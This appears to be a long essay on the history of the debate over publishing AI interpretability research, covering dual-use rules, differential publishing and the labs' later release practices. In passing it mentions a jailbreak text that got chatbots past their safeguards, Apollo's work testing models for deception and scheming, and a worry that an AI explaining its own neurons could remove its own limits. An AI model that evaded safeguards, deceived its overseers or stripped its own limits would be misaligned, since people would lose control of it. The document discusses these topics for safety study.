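| Every capabilities researcher saves a week | 1 researcher-year | 1% | about 190 researcher-years | 1.9% |
| A few specialists use it, but most interpretability researchers already had it privately | 0.05 researcher-years | 0.05% | 10 researcher-years | 0.1% |

In the first case, the commenter is right. Publication saves capabilities researchers ten times as much work as it saves interpretability researchers, but interpretability gains ten times as much relative to the size of its field.

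The second case reverses this because the benefit to capabilities grows with the number of people working on them. If each of them saves a fraction $t$ of a year, then $c = tC$, and the size of the field cancels out, leaving $t$ on the right-hand side of the inequality. With these numbers, publishing does more for capabilities if each researcher saves more than about half a week. An explanation that only a few specialists read is more like the first case. A technique that ends up in standard software is more like the second, since another thousand engineers can use it with almost no extra work.

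The third case reverses the sign for a different reason. If a private document has already reached most of the people who would use a result for interpretability, publication adds little for them but still gives the result to everyone else. Differential publishing depends on this comparison between publication and private sharing, whereas the commenter had compared publication with secrecy. Hobbhahn and Chan believed that a small community produced most of the direct benefit, which would favour starting with a private document. If the field mainly needs new people, that belief is wrong and the first case is more realistic.

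Publishing everything could be harmful even if publishing almost any given paper is good, because one rare, very influential result can outweigh the rest. If ninety-nine out of a hundred papers resemble the first case, together they give interpretability a relative gain of about 89% of a year's work (99 times 0.9%). The remaining paper would cancel all of that gain if it advanced capabilities by eleven months more than it advanced interpretability.

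The calculation also treats interpretability as if it were all of alignment, so it leaves out the theorists whose time Soares wanted to protect.

The thread contained little evidence beyond H3 and Hyena. A later essay on a Stanford University website, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits sustained study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models, though it counts engineers' informal analysis as interpretability.

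#### Would anyone publish a complete explanation?

A reader raised a harder case, asking whether the inventor of a tool that could explain every circuit in a network in plain terms should publish it. The reply was that the case was unclear but not central, because the main reason to publish was to speed up interpretability research, and with such a tool that research would be nearly finished.

That answer leaves out the people at other companies who would use the tool. If its inventor kept it private, they would keep building models they couldn't inspect. 1a3orn had made the same point about ordinary interpretability software earlier that month, and it applies even more strongly to a tool that works.

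### Could publication norms change the speed of AI?

The commenter who favoured publication also thought LessWrong rewarded people too much for caution about capabilities. They argued that once researchers had decided not to aim at advancing capabilities, the side effects of their work probably didn't matter much in expectation. Someone else objected that people with good intentions could still advance capabilities, and gave the example of Gwern, a pseudonymous writer. Gwern didn't seem to be trying to advance capabilities, but several deep learning researchers had said that Gwern influenced them.

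A supporter of publication doubted that Gwern accounted for even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities. Someone replied that hardly any individual did, but that norms for a whole field, like those Hobbhahn and Chan were discussing, might change the speed of capabilities progress by on the order of 10%. They added that this could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how likely one thought an AI catastrophe was.

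If powerful AI were otherwise ten years away, 10% faster progress would bring it forward by about eleven months. Nobody in the thread explained where the 10% came from. It seems high for norms covering only interpretability, since Hobbhahn and Chan could name only two capabilities papers that had drawn on the field. It's more plausible if the same norms spread to other research. The supporter of publication accepted that norms could substantially affect capabilities, but thought they would substantially affect interpretability too, and that the proposed norms would on balance increase the danger.

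Hobbhahn and Chan were willing to hold back a result if they strongly suspected it would advance capabilities, but they rejected general caution about interpretability. A physicist with a specific reason to think that research on nuclear fission could produce a bomb might withhold it, but physicists shouldn't stop publishing because physics might somehow help build one. Those who favored more caution replied that the early fission researchers had not been working on weapons either.

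#### A bet on Olah's articles

The two also disagreed about whether interpretability was safer than other machine-learning research. The sceptic said that someone trying to build AGI as fast as possible would want to hire Chris Olah. His articles appeared on many university reading lists, and the sceptic took this as a sign that they made people better engineers. The other replied that courses assign the articles because they are interesting and well presented, just as courses teach proofs that working engineers seldom need, and that engineers would be more likely to recommend advice on debugging or using software libraries.

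They tried to turn this into a bet on a survey that would ask good machine-learning engineers to each list the ten best things to read. The bet was on whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would be among the ten most mentioned. The supporter of publication thought the odds were about four to one against, and offered to bet at even odds. The sceptic wanted two to one. Those odds imply a probability of about 20% for the supporter and between a third and a half for the sceptic, a smaller gap than their argument suggested. Neither ran the survey, which would have measured what engineers find useful to read but not how much faster they build AI as a result.

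### Anthropic's incentives

The sceptic also objected to relying on researchers' intentions because Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. A reader asked why the company's aims should count against its interpretability team, which wasn't trying to build more powerful models. The sceptic answered that an organisation's incentives usually predict behaviour better than one team's stated aims, and guessed that the team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights useful to the rest of the company.

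Someone else would have been surprised if managers were setting capabilities targets for the team. They expected the team to choose its own research almost freely, with the company influencing it mostly through hiring and culture. The sceptic then described a subtler pressure. People want their colleagues to be excited by their work, and colleagues at Anthropic would be most excited by results that made models more useful. The sceptic thought this influence on the team was substantial, though probably not the main one.

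Another participant believed that Anthropic would be delighted if interpretability made models much better understood without making them smarter, but was sure that the company supported the research partly because it might bring a capabilities advantage. They did not object to this, as long as the researchers had some power and could expect Anthropic to use their results responsibly.

Nobody in this exchange offered evidence from inside Anthropic. One reader cited Olah's March statement that the company weighed the effects of each release, which suggests that the team cared about the problem but doesn't show what pressures it faced.

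Even if the sceptic was right about the pressure, it might not lead Anthropic to publish more dangerous results. Commercial incentives could push researchers towards questions with capabilities value, but they also give a company a reason to keep its methods for building better models secret. The greater risk of publication would then come from findings like induction heads, whose commercial value was hard to see at the time.

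### Payor and the transformer circuits work

James Payor wanted most interpretability research to stay private. He thought whole classes of it were about understanding architectures in ways that would make them easier to improve. He also disliked the idea of publishing to make the field prestigious, because capabilities researchers would give the most prestige to whatever helped them most. He called this "drinking from a poisoned well".

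Payor described interpretability as an attempt to gain slack, a margin between how well people understand their networks and how complicated those networks are. Capabilities researchers then use up that margin by building something larger or more complex. For example, understanding how training signals pass through a deep network might help someone train a deeper one. He admitted that his examples weren't great.

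He thought the harmful publications included Anthropic's series on transformer circuits, which contained the induction-head research. A commenter, probably Nanda judging by a joke about trying too hard to go viral on Twitter, had the opposite impression, that interpretability researchers published too little for wide audiences, particularly at conferences. The commenter thought excellent work such as the transformer circuits series could fascinate many other researchers and lead them to do useful interpretability work, which would be a huge benefit.

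Payor agreed that the series was great and was glad to have read it, but still expected that publishing it had been pretty harmful. He said it could also fascinate people who wanted to improve architectures, and gave Hyena as an example. He thought improving a network was easier than understanding it, and that capabilities research had far more people, attention and rewards. He preferred to recruit through workshops and similar gatherings where the organisers choose whom to invite.

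Payor said that not much had happened yet in either direction, so his view was mostly a forecast. His preferred policy also has a difficulty, because a workshop's organisers can invite only people they know about, whereas he had benefited from reading the research because Anthropic had published it.

There was no working example of private sharing across organisations. Payor said that, without better ideas, he mostly meant keeping results within a single research group. He had no good answer for independent researchers or small organisations. He wondered about a version of arXiv or LessWrong where authors choose their readers, perhaps with legal documents in which readers promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but he couldn't picture it working.

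### Murfet wants to recruit academics

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, saw publication as a way to change what academics work on. He argued that people with the skills for interpretability could often also do capabilities research, and that academics and their students were going to publish something. He asked whether readers would rather they published alignment work or capabilities work.

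Some of his colleagues were already writing many papers for leading machine-learning conferences. He expected that if he persuaded them to try interpretability, they would do it out of interest or for status, and would prefer topics that were also useful for capabilities. He still thought this would be an improvement. He doubted that alignment research could speed up by several orders of magnitude without many academics, and favoured recruiting them aggressively.

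Murfet's argument makes the relative-progress calculation depend on what a recruit would otherwise have done. A paper that attracts a capabilities researcher to interpretability moves effort from capabilities to interpretability, even if the recruit's new work has some capabilities value. But if the recruit would otherwise have worked outside AI, the same work adds to capabilities research.

Recruitment would also make secrecy harder. Murfet pointed out that successful recruitment would dilute LessWrong's influence over how the field published. Academics need papers for their careers and might never have heard of Hobbhahn and Chan's four audiences. Soares hoped for a community that could both grow quickly and keep its sensitive results private, but this would depend on persuading newcomers to accept restrictions that their universities don't reward.

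Other commenters supported publication for related reasons. One said that many experienced academics considered the aims of mechanistic interpretability too ambitious, and that published successes might change their minds. Another feared that outsiders would assume the worst about the field if its researchers suddenly stopped publishing. A third suggested that interpretability might settle disagreements about how hard alignment is without making it easier, and that clear evidence that alignment is hard could help governments regulate AI.

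### One tech tree

One commenter challenged differential publishing more fundamentally. Like Lucius, they judged interpretability by whether researchers could rewrite a network by hand. They imagined a tool that explained how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chose its moves so completely that a programmer could reproduce the algorithm in C without the network, and they expected such a tool to lead to large capabilities gains. They thought tools that couldn't do anything like this were probably safe to publish but wouldn't help much with alignment.

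The commenter called it "all one tech tree", borrowing a term from strategy games in which players must discover some technologies before others. Quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs, and they doubted that the theory of neural networks had separate branches for building a powerful AI and for giving it the right goal. They thought the second task was probably harder, so anyone who solved alignment would have worked out most of how to build AGI on the way, perhaps by accident.

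Hobbhahn and Chan accepted that some insights might help alignment slightly more than capabilities, but doubted that anyone could identify them in advance. Researchers would often find out only years later, after the field had worked out all of a discovery's uses.

If that is right, Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure can still separate weak results from powerful ones, which would go to a private circle. But it can't identify powerful results that are safe to publish, because there would be hardly any. Researchers would have to either withhold the discoveries that alignment most needed or publish them and accept the gain in capabilities.

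The reactor comparison is less discouraging than it first appears. Reactors and bombs depend on the same physics, but a bomb also needs a weapon design and highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a power station doesn't need. When technologies share a foundation but differ in later steps, people have some chance of controlling one at those steps without giving up the other. For interpretability, this would mean looking beyond the broad theory to the particular tools and uses that follow from it.

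## May to October 2023: attempts to tell safe interpretability from risky

Differential publishing works only if researchers can guess how much a result will help capabilities, and Hobbhahn and Chan had offered little more than rough ratings for three kinds of result. Over the next six months, other people in AI safety tried to write firmer rules. Most of these were about which projects to choose, because avoiding a risky project means there are no results to keep secret.

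### Does a project give people more control?

In May, Nicholas Kross called interpretability research dangerous if it makes an AI system more capable without aligning it better with human goals. Kross then offered some rules of thumb:

| What the project does | Kross's rating |
|---|---|
| Gives a sharper picture of a model's thinking, but no reliable way to change it | Dangerous |
| Makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train | Dangerous |
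| Helps people steer a model's behaviour | Less dangerous |
| Makes a model that people rely on weaker or narrower, but safer | Less dangerous |

Kross doubted that understanding an AI would help without the ability to control it, just as a better forecast of the angle of impact doesn't help someone in a self-driving car that is about to hit a wall. But Kross also thought that nobody could get better at steering a boat without knowing where it was, so interpretability was probably essential for controlling AI, even though many of the findings needed for control count as dangerous under these rules when they first appear.

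Kross also imagined a laboratory that reads everyone else's research and never releases its own. No developer could use its safety methods, so its donors would be wasting their money. If it shared results with a few leading AI companies, they would probably use them to make their models more capable, whatever their intentions. If it published, every other company could do the same. Kross thought an organisation with careful rules might avoid these problems.

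A commenter objected that Kross was confusing a trade-off with a prohibition. The definition compares a project's effects on capabilities and alignment, while the rule about training depends only on capabilities. A method that made training 1% cheaper and gave developers a reliable test for deception would break the rule without being dangerous under the definition. Kross replied that most interpretability research makes it more efficient to train or use dangerous models, so both the definition and the rule fit. That holds only if the gains for alignment are usually small, which people were still debating.

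Another reader pointed out that whether control is good depends on who has it. Someone who could steer a language model's values could use the model to mass-produce fake news with a consistent ideology. Kross agreed, and thought the most likely route to catastrophe began with powerful people using an AI they controlled to stay in power.

Kross conceded that companies often ignored interpretability findings or got little practical use from them. This is evidence that the research had little effect, good or bad, but Kross still concluded that the danger from AI would tend to rise if safety-minded researchers kept entering the field.

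### Values, plans and who reads the results

In July, Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risks, published *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023). They ranked topics within the field and argued that studying an AI's values was much safer than studying its plans, because developers can use what they learn about its plans to make it plan better. They also thought some research was too narrow to help anyone build a better model.

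The preference for studying values is reasonable but hard to apply. Knowing that a chess program's goal is to win doesn't improve its play, whereas knowing how it picks a move might. But nobody in 2023 could separate the parts of a language model that held values from the parts that made plans. The same methods would also work for both, since a researcher who trains a probe to detect a goal can train another to detect a step in a plan by changing the labels on the examples.

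Shovelain and Mckernon also considered it much safer to make AI understandable to humans than to other AI systems. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. In May, the LessWrong user RicG had argued that letting AGI do this kind of work on itself would be suicidal. A system that could explain its own neurons and also write code might find and remove what limits it, then repeat the process with the improved version.

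One person in the discussion thought OpenAI's experiment slightly reduced the danger because it helped people check a model. They expected trouble to start when people left the process to run by itself. The reply was that improvement might be too fast for human supervisors to follow, so the law should forbid AI companies from using AGI to examine itself.

That rule restricts what companies do with a finding, so it is awkward to apply to publication. Once researchers have explained a circuit in plain English, a language model can read the explanation too.

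#### Is Chinchilla an example?

To show that understanding models makes them more capable, Shovelain and Mckernon cited DeepMind's work on a language model called Chinchilla. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The two numbers should grow at the same rate, so a developer with four times as much computing power should double both. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained according to this finding, outperformed its competitors.

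The Chinchilla result is a scaling law, which relates a model's performance to its size, data and computation. DeepMind discovered it by training hundreds of models and comparing how well they predicted text. DeepMind didn't need to look inside any of them, so this was not mechanistic interpretability. If it counted, so would many ordinary machine-learning experiments, and the worry would be about AI research in general. Without Chinchilla, the article's only evidence that interpretability had already improved models was Hobbhahn and Chan's remark about the two papers that drew on induction heads.

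#### Their advice to researchers

Shovelain and Mckernon suggested working on something other than interpretability, or choosing a safer topic within it. They said researchers who were confident they could do riskier work safely should share it selectively. They compared this to the way a few very secure laboratories still keep the smallpox virus because scientists might need it.

They recognised that if careful people left the field, commercial researchers might continue the work less cautiously. But they suspected that commercial researchers vastly outnumbered safety-minded ones, so the departures might make little difference. The same imbalance would limit how much careful people could slow AI by holding back.

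### Weighing instead of sorting

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, disagreed that safety researchers were too few to matter. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a LessWrong post from that spring, Steiner estimated that AI workers outnumbered alignment researchers by about 1,000 to 1. But ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, had only about 50 papers on making deep learning robust to unusual inputs, so one more good paper would add 2%. Most of the 50 also had little to do with superintelligent AI, so Steiner guessed that a safety researcher working on robustness effectively had only about ten competitors.

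Steiner's figure of ten is a guess, but it was right to count only people who might have found the same result themselves. How much a publication speeds up progress depends on how soon someone else would have found that result, and most people who work on AI aren't looking for it.

Steiner also doubted that research is good or bad in itself. Like the commenter who had called everything "one tech tree", Steiner pictured a game in which players with different motives unlock technologies. The final technologies include superintelligent AIs that are safe to build and ones that aren't. In this picture, a discovery is good if getting it without having to work for it would make a safe one more likely to come first, given what everyone else is doing. Whether a finding is good could change from year to year, so Steiner gave few general rules and suggested asking whether other people would like to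 use the finding and how they could use it for something unrelated to alignment.

Steiner worried less about research that other people wanted for its original purpose. Companies like reinforcement learning from human feedback because it makes models do what people want, which is also why alignment researchers worked on it. It could still do harm by making larger models profitable before anyone knew how to align them. Research on one component of an alignment plan is harder to judge, because others can use the component and ignore the plan. Many interpretability findings are such components.

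Steiner thought researchers should mostly not look for results that would be bad for others to know. Steiner saw niche uses for secrecy, such as when someone learned something surprising halfway through a project, but thought secrets otherwise lost their value quickly. Steiner also found the strategic case for the unpublished research at MIRI and Anthropic pretty weak.

The LessWrong user jimrandomh wanted to get rid of yes-or-no labels. In *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, jimrandomh argued that most practical alignment techniques bring powerful AI closer and also improve the chance that it goes well, so people should compare the two amounts:

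$$R = \frac{\text{improvement in the chance of success}}{\text{acceleration of powerful AI}}$$

On this measure, reinforcement learning from human feedback does poorly. It helps a lot with the alignment companies need to sell a product, but much less with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. jimrandomh expected that people who joined OpenAI to work on alignment would look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. Those who had many ideas and were willing to drop the bad ones would probably do better than those devoted to one big idea.

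A researcher can use a ratio to rank two projects without deciding that either is completely safe. But the ratio doesn't determine how high $R$ must be for publication to be worthwhile, and it is useless when both effects are tiny. If a finding about a toy network might save each side anything from a minute to a day, $R$ could be almost any number.

The same difficulty has come up outside interpretability. A later post, *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, warns against trying to improve only the kinds of reasoning that alignment research needs. Its example is the discovery that models do better when told to think step by step. This looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but according to the post it led to reasoning models, a major advance in capabilities.

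### Ségerie on false confidence

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, from August 2023, includes a section on how interpretability research might do more harm than good. One possible harm, unrelated to capabilities, is that the research can give people a false sense of understanding. Ségerie spent five hours studying the mechanism of induction heads and felt much better informed, but later thought this feeling was mostly an illusion. Ségerie also cited tests showing that most tools for highlighting the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer are generally misleading.

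Ségerie also feared that large companies used some safety research to make their capabilities research look legitimate. Conjecture's team had made a similar point about overselling in 2022. Ségerie added that safety researchers were too easily impressed by interpretability. Another team had recently found text that got leading chatbots past their safeguards, without studying the models' internals. Ségerie suspected that the AI safety community would have been extremely excited by the same result if it had come from an interpretability team.

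A finding that helps nobody build a better model can still lead a company to believe its model is safe, and rules that sort results by their effect on capabilities don't address that risk.

On capabilities, Ségerie argued that good interpretability would help developers make models cheaper before it helped anyone supervise them. An engineer can measure whether a change makes a model faster, but there is no clear measure of safety to optimise. One of Ségerie's examples was the logit lens, a method for reading a model's provisional answer partway through its layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, it computes

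$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^{(\ell)})$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the table that the model normally uses only after its last layer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the model has already settled on a word halfway through, a developer can skip the remaining layers and save time. Ségerie cited a paper that sped up a model with a very similar method and thought this, rather than an oversight system for deception, was the logit lens's concrete application. But Ségerie acknowledged that the paper didn't cite the logit lens. It shows that the idea is useful for capabilities, not that the engineers learned it from interpretability researchers.

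Like Soares, Ségerie expected that researchers would be unable to publish interpretability research safely once it became useful. Anyone defending the field should therefore explain why its benefits outweigh these harms, not just list the benefits.

### The H3 case study

In September a forum user who had only recently heard of H3 wrote *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* about it. The user doubted that H3 or Hyena would bring powerful AI much sooner, or that this kind of design would become the best available. But the two papers showed that understanding AI systems better could help make them more capable, and the user took this as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research.

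The user thought interpretability researchers could learn from the armed forces, which let their own scientists see research without making it public, and could use looser rules than the military because nobody was trying very hard to steal their results. But the user also thought secrecy would greatly slow progress, because publication drives science forward, and couldn't decide whether publishing was worth the risk.

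Lawrence Chan replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. Earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability, but as far as Chan knew, none had contributed to the most advanced models, and no real gain from them had persisted as models grew. Chan cited the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation tend to overtake designs with extra structure built in by people. When asked for exceptions besides attention, someone named three standard parts of a transformer: connections that let information skip a layer, better ways of marking a token's position, and a step that keeps the numbers in a vector within a workable range.

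Chan was describing the record up to September 2023. As in April, Chan thought one rare success could have a very large effect, and did not conclude that researchers should publish everything.

#### Just as few results for alignment

A critic of the field found this defence inadequate, arguing that interpretability had produced hardly any lasting improvements in either capabilities or alignment, and that far more good papers used it for capabilities than for alignment. Alignment was also harder and had fewer people working on it, so the critic expected capabilities researchers to be the first to use any finding that could help both.

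The one new alignment method that the critic could name was activation steering. In its simplest form, a researcher runs a model on two contrasting prompts and subtracts one internal vector from the other. Adding the difference while the model works on something else pushes its behaviour towards the first prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{A} - h_{B})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The method came from a group working on shard theory, an account of how trained systems acquire values. The critic thought the group had found a way to influence behaviour because it studied values. Anthropic, on this view, had explored transformers in general and found mostly things that were useful for capabilities, because there are more of those to find.

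The critic therefore advised researchers to study models' values, or other parts that mattered directly for alignment. The critic thought solving superposition would probably do more harm than good, though less if AGI was close. Researchers who found the parts of a network that search for solutions should, in the critic's view, tell only the alignment teams at leading companies and some outside researchers, who would all have to keep the finding from anyone who might use it to make AI more capable.

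#### In defence of exploration

A defender of exploratory research answered that the critic was judging it by an aim it didn't have. Researchers who want a complete mechanistic understanding of models are not trying to fix one problem in today's models, so a shortage of new alignment methods is not evidence that they have failed. In the defender's view, a critic should instead argue that they are not getting closer to that understanding, that nobody can reach it, or that it would be useless. The defender thought the case for trying was good enough to justify some investment.

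The list of alignment methods was also too short. Another team had developed a similar steering technique at about the same time, apparently after studying a small model trained on the board game Othello. The defender suggested Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts in language models as another candidate.

The critic replied that research could be ambitious and still have a target. Researchers could choose questions whose answers would help mainly with alignment, and report only the findings relevant to those questions. Another participant thought targeted research could show that a known problem exists, but that exploration was more likely to help with problems nobody had thought of yet. The same person questioned whether "capabilities is easier" implies "capabilities will gain more". One more way to improve a model may add little for developers who already have many, while a single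 workable method could help alignment researchers a great deal if they have none.

One commenter feared that research into when models show situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and what is happening to them, would help someone increase it. Another person replied that testing the models' behaviour would probably teach that someone more. They added that if mechanistic interpretability had achieved little for safety, people should be equally sceptical about what it could do for capabilities.

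Someone else proposed studying models that are easy to understand from the start and very different from the leading ones, so that any improvements would be hard to transfer to those. A supporter compared this to building a very safe campfire next to someone building a huge, dangerous bonfire.

### Three results under the rules

Nobody applied all these rules to the same research, but three results from the debate make a fair test of them: Nanda's study of modular addition, activation steering, and the discovery of induction heads. Nanda studied a small network that had learned addition modulo a prime number, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Nanda worked out that the network represents numbers as rotations around a circle and combines the angles.

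| Rule | Modular addition | Activation steering | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kross: does it increase control? | Dangerous, if it only improves the picture | Less dangerous | Dangerous |
| Shovelain and Mckernon: is it narrow, or about values? | Safer because it is narrow | Safer if it concerns values | Riskier |
| Steiner: who else would use it, and for what? | Few people | Many, often for its intended purpose | Designers of new architectures |
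| jimrandomh: what is the ratio? | Unclear, since both effects are tiny | Good if it helps with more than products | Depends on how much H3 matters |
| September critic: is it aimed at alignment? | No, so a poor choice | Yes | No, and probably harmful |

The rules conflict most over the modular addition study. Shovelain and Mckernon gave it as an example of research too narrow to apply directly to capabilities, but Kross's rule puts it in the same category as induction heads. Hobbhahn and Chan had suggested that other people might use it to understand why networks sometimes generalise quickly, and then change training so that networks learn faster. They still thought the study clearly did more good than harm. Nanda said this kind of interpretability worried him least, because it dealt with toy models far from the leading ones.

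Steering gets the best ratings, but partly because the rules barely cover who does the steering. A company can use the method to make a model more honest or to make it flatter customers.

Most of the rules would class the research on induction heads as risky, but everyone who wrote them could already have known about H3. Anthropic's team first described the heads in models with only two layers, which could easily have passed for narrow research in 2021. Kross's rule would have flagged the work in time, but it would also have flagged most other attempts to explain a network.

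### The cost of caution

In October, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* quoted Shovelain and Mckernon's advice as an example of what was going wrong. The writer thought the fear of advancing timelines was paralysing the alignment community. They argued that a law to slow AI applies to nearly everyone, and an agreement between companies applies at least to those that sign it, but individuals who drop projects or withhold papers slow only the people who were already worried.

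In the comments, the October essay's author suggested that fear was distorting people's estimates. Almost any effect of a paper on the future of AI is indirect and uncertain, but frightened people believe an uncertain story about how a paper might do harm and dismiss an equally uncertain one about how it might help. All the sorting rules depend on such estimates, so this bias would make any of them too strict.

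Steven Byrnes, who had commented on Olah's views in 2019, agreed that withdrawal had costs but thought it would be a mistake to ignore timelines. He argued that some actions bring AI much closer for a tiny gain in safety, and that people won't notice which ones if they refuse to think about timelines. Another commenter argued that it was safer to err on the side of caution. If the cautious are wrong and everyone follows their advice, experimental alignment research slows down, but capabilities research slows down even more. This assumes that capabilities researchers would hold back too, but the essay's main complaint was that most of them wouldn't.

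Nobody counted the researchers who had given up a project or a career for this reason. Some people were anxious, like the commenter in April who had a nearly finished paper and didn't know whom to show it to. But the field still attracted researchers. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp*, a later post, called it obvious that interpretability would speed up capabilities more than safety, and expressed surprise that so many bright young researchers were taking it up because they feared AI.

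Nanda had addressed these newcomers in the thread about H3. He thought that interpretability was still reasonably far from being dangerous, that a thriving academic field was worth some side effects on capabilities, and that serious barriers to publishing would be toxic to such a field. He wrote that junior people "get way too stressed about this and should chill out", because their first piece of work was highly unlikely to have any effect, good or bad. A commenter on the October essay gave beginners similar advice, but thought researchers had to be more careful as their careers advanced.

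## What research groups did with their results after 2023

In May 2023, five weeks after Marius Hobbhahn's essay with Lawrence Chan, Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch in London, with Hobbhahn as director. It planned to test AI models for deception. It was also working on superposition, and Hobbhahn and Chan had thought a breakthrough there might greatly improve AI capabilities. Apollo hoped that academics and AI companies would extend its results, so Hobbhahn needed a way to decide which ones his staff could share.

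### Apollo Research puts differential publishing into practice

That July, Apollo Research (2023) described its procedure in *Security at Apollo Research*. Every new project started as secret, known only to selected people, who could include outsiders. The director could then make it public, or make it private, which opened it to all employees and possibly some outside groups. Before deciding, the director consulted whoever had proposed the project and sometimes a member of the security team. Anyone who wanted to share a project more widely had to justify doing so. Apollo planned to reassess each project at every stage, widen access gradually, and be cautious in unclear cases. It also promised to actively try to publish everything it considered safe.

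Apollo gave its levels the same three names that Conjecture had used in 2022, but made results much easier to release. Conjecture required every member of a project to agree, whereas at Apollo one person decided. This avoids deadlock but removes the outside approval that Conjecture had planned to require. Apollo said only that it might give trusted outsiders a say later.

Apollo sought to keep secret any of its findings that might help people misuse AI or speed up AI progress without a proportional gain in safety. It also had to protect the confidential information of the companies whose models it tested. For this it proposed nondisclosure agreements and software that would hide which company had made a model by showing researchers only the label "model 1". If a test required access to a model's internals, Apollo was willing to work in a guarded room at the company, on computers with no outside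 connection, or to give the company the tests to run itself.

The company published a new version in November 2025, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

| | July 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level for a new project | Secret | The most restrictive level |
| Levels | Secret, private, public | Not named |
| Who decides | The director, after consultation | Not stated |
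| Sensitive details in publications | Not mentioned | Apollo redacts them |
| Security practices | Mostly undisclosed | Aligned with the ISO 27001 and SOC 2 standards, with formal certification under way |
| Payment by companies under evaluation | Not mentioned | Fees for the work only, never dependent on the result |

Apollo described only some of its norms in 2025 and linked to the earlier post, so the gaps in the right-hand column don't mean that it had dropped those rules. Its stated reason for caution did become more general. In 2023 Apollo worried that a fundamental insight might speed up AI, and in 2025 it wrote that its research might pose risks if certain parties obtained it.

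The change fits what Apollo was studying. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists its first priority as the science of scheming, meaning whether and how future models will come to pursue hidden goals of their own, and its second as evaluations. A theory of superposition is more likely to suggest a better architecture than a finding that a model deceives its users.

At least one organisation has used differential publishing for years. Neither version of the norms includes figures for how many projects stayed secret or how long the others were delayed, so outsiders can't tell how much the practice has changed what that organisation publishes.

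### Conjecture and MIRI change direction

Conjecture soon had little interpretability research to keep secret. In February 2023 it announced that it would try to build AI systems that reason in humanlike steps people can follow, an approach it called cognitive emulation. Lee Sharkey, who had led much of its work on superposition, helped found Apollo. That August, Connor Leahy posted a talk in which he argued that interpretability would probably be net dangerous by default.

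By then, MIRI had some evidence about Nate Soares's 2018 prediction that secrecy would speed up its research. In December 2020 it announced that the research it had kept private had largely failed. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in that research to make it their main effort. Secrecy may not have been to blame, since the problem was very hard and much public research on it had also stalled. But secrecy kept outsiders from spotting mistakes during the work and from learning much from the failure afterwards.

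In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Soares and Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

### What the large companies released

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept publishing interpretability research. These are some of their main releases after the sparse autoencoder papers of autumn 2023:

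| Date | Company | Research | What outsiders could download |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet | The paper and examples of features |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | A sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 | The paper, code, and autoencoders for the much smaller GPT-2 |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope, more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models | The autoencoders themselves |
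| March 2025 | Anthropic | A method for tracing the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer | The papers and, from May, code for open models |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Small transformers with most weights set to zero, which makes their circuits easier to trace | The paper, code and models |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | A tool that turns Claude's internal activity into text | The paper, code, and trained versions for open models |

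All three companies published their methods but withheld the weights of their commercial models and most tools that depend on them. A sparse autoencoder for Claude would be of little use to outsiders, because they can't obtain the internal vectors it takes as input. The 2026 tool, however, starts out as copies of the model it explains, so releasing the Claude version would mean releasing something very close to Claude. Commercial interest and ordinary security are enough to explain these choices, whether or not the companies also worried about infohazards.

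Anthropic also kept sharing unfinished work. In *Circuits Updates May 2023*, its interpretability team shared developing ideas with other researchers, along with minor points that it would probably never turn into a paper. The team was still posting such updates in October 2026, and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The updates appear on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* website, which also carries the two long papers on tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku.

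All this shows that Anthropic didn't keep all of its interpretability research private. Chris Olah said in 2023 that the company weighed each release, but it has not published a list of the results it decided not to release.

### DeepMind tightens its rules

The clearest report of a company becoming more secretive came on 1 April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The motive was commercial. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI.

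DeepMind's new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers for general use, the first of which Google researchers published in 2017. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that DeepMind also reportedly held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

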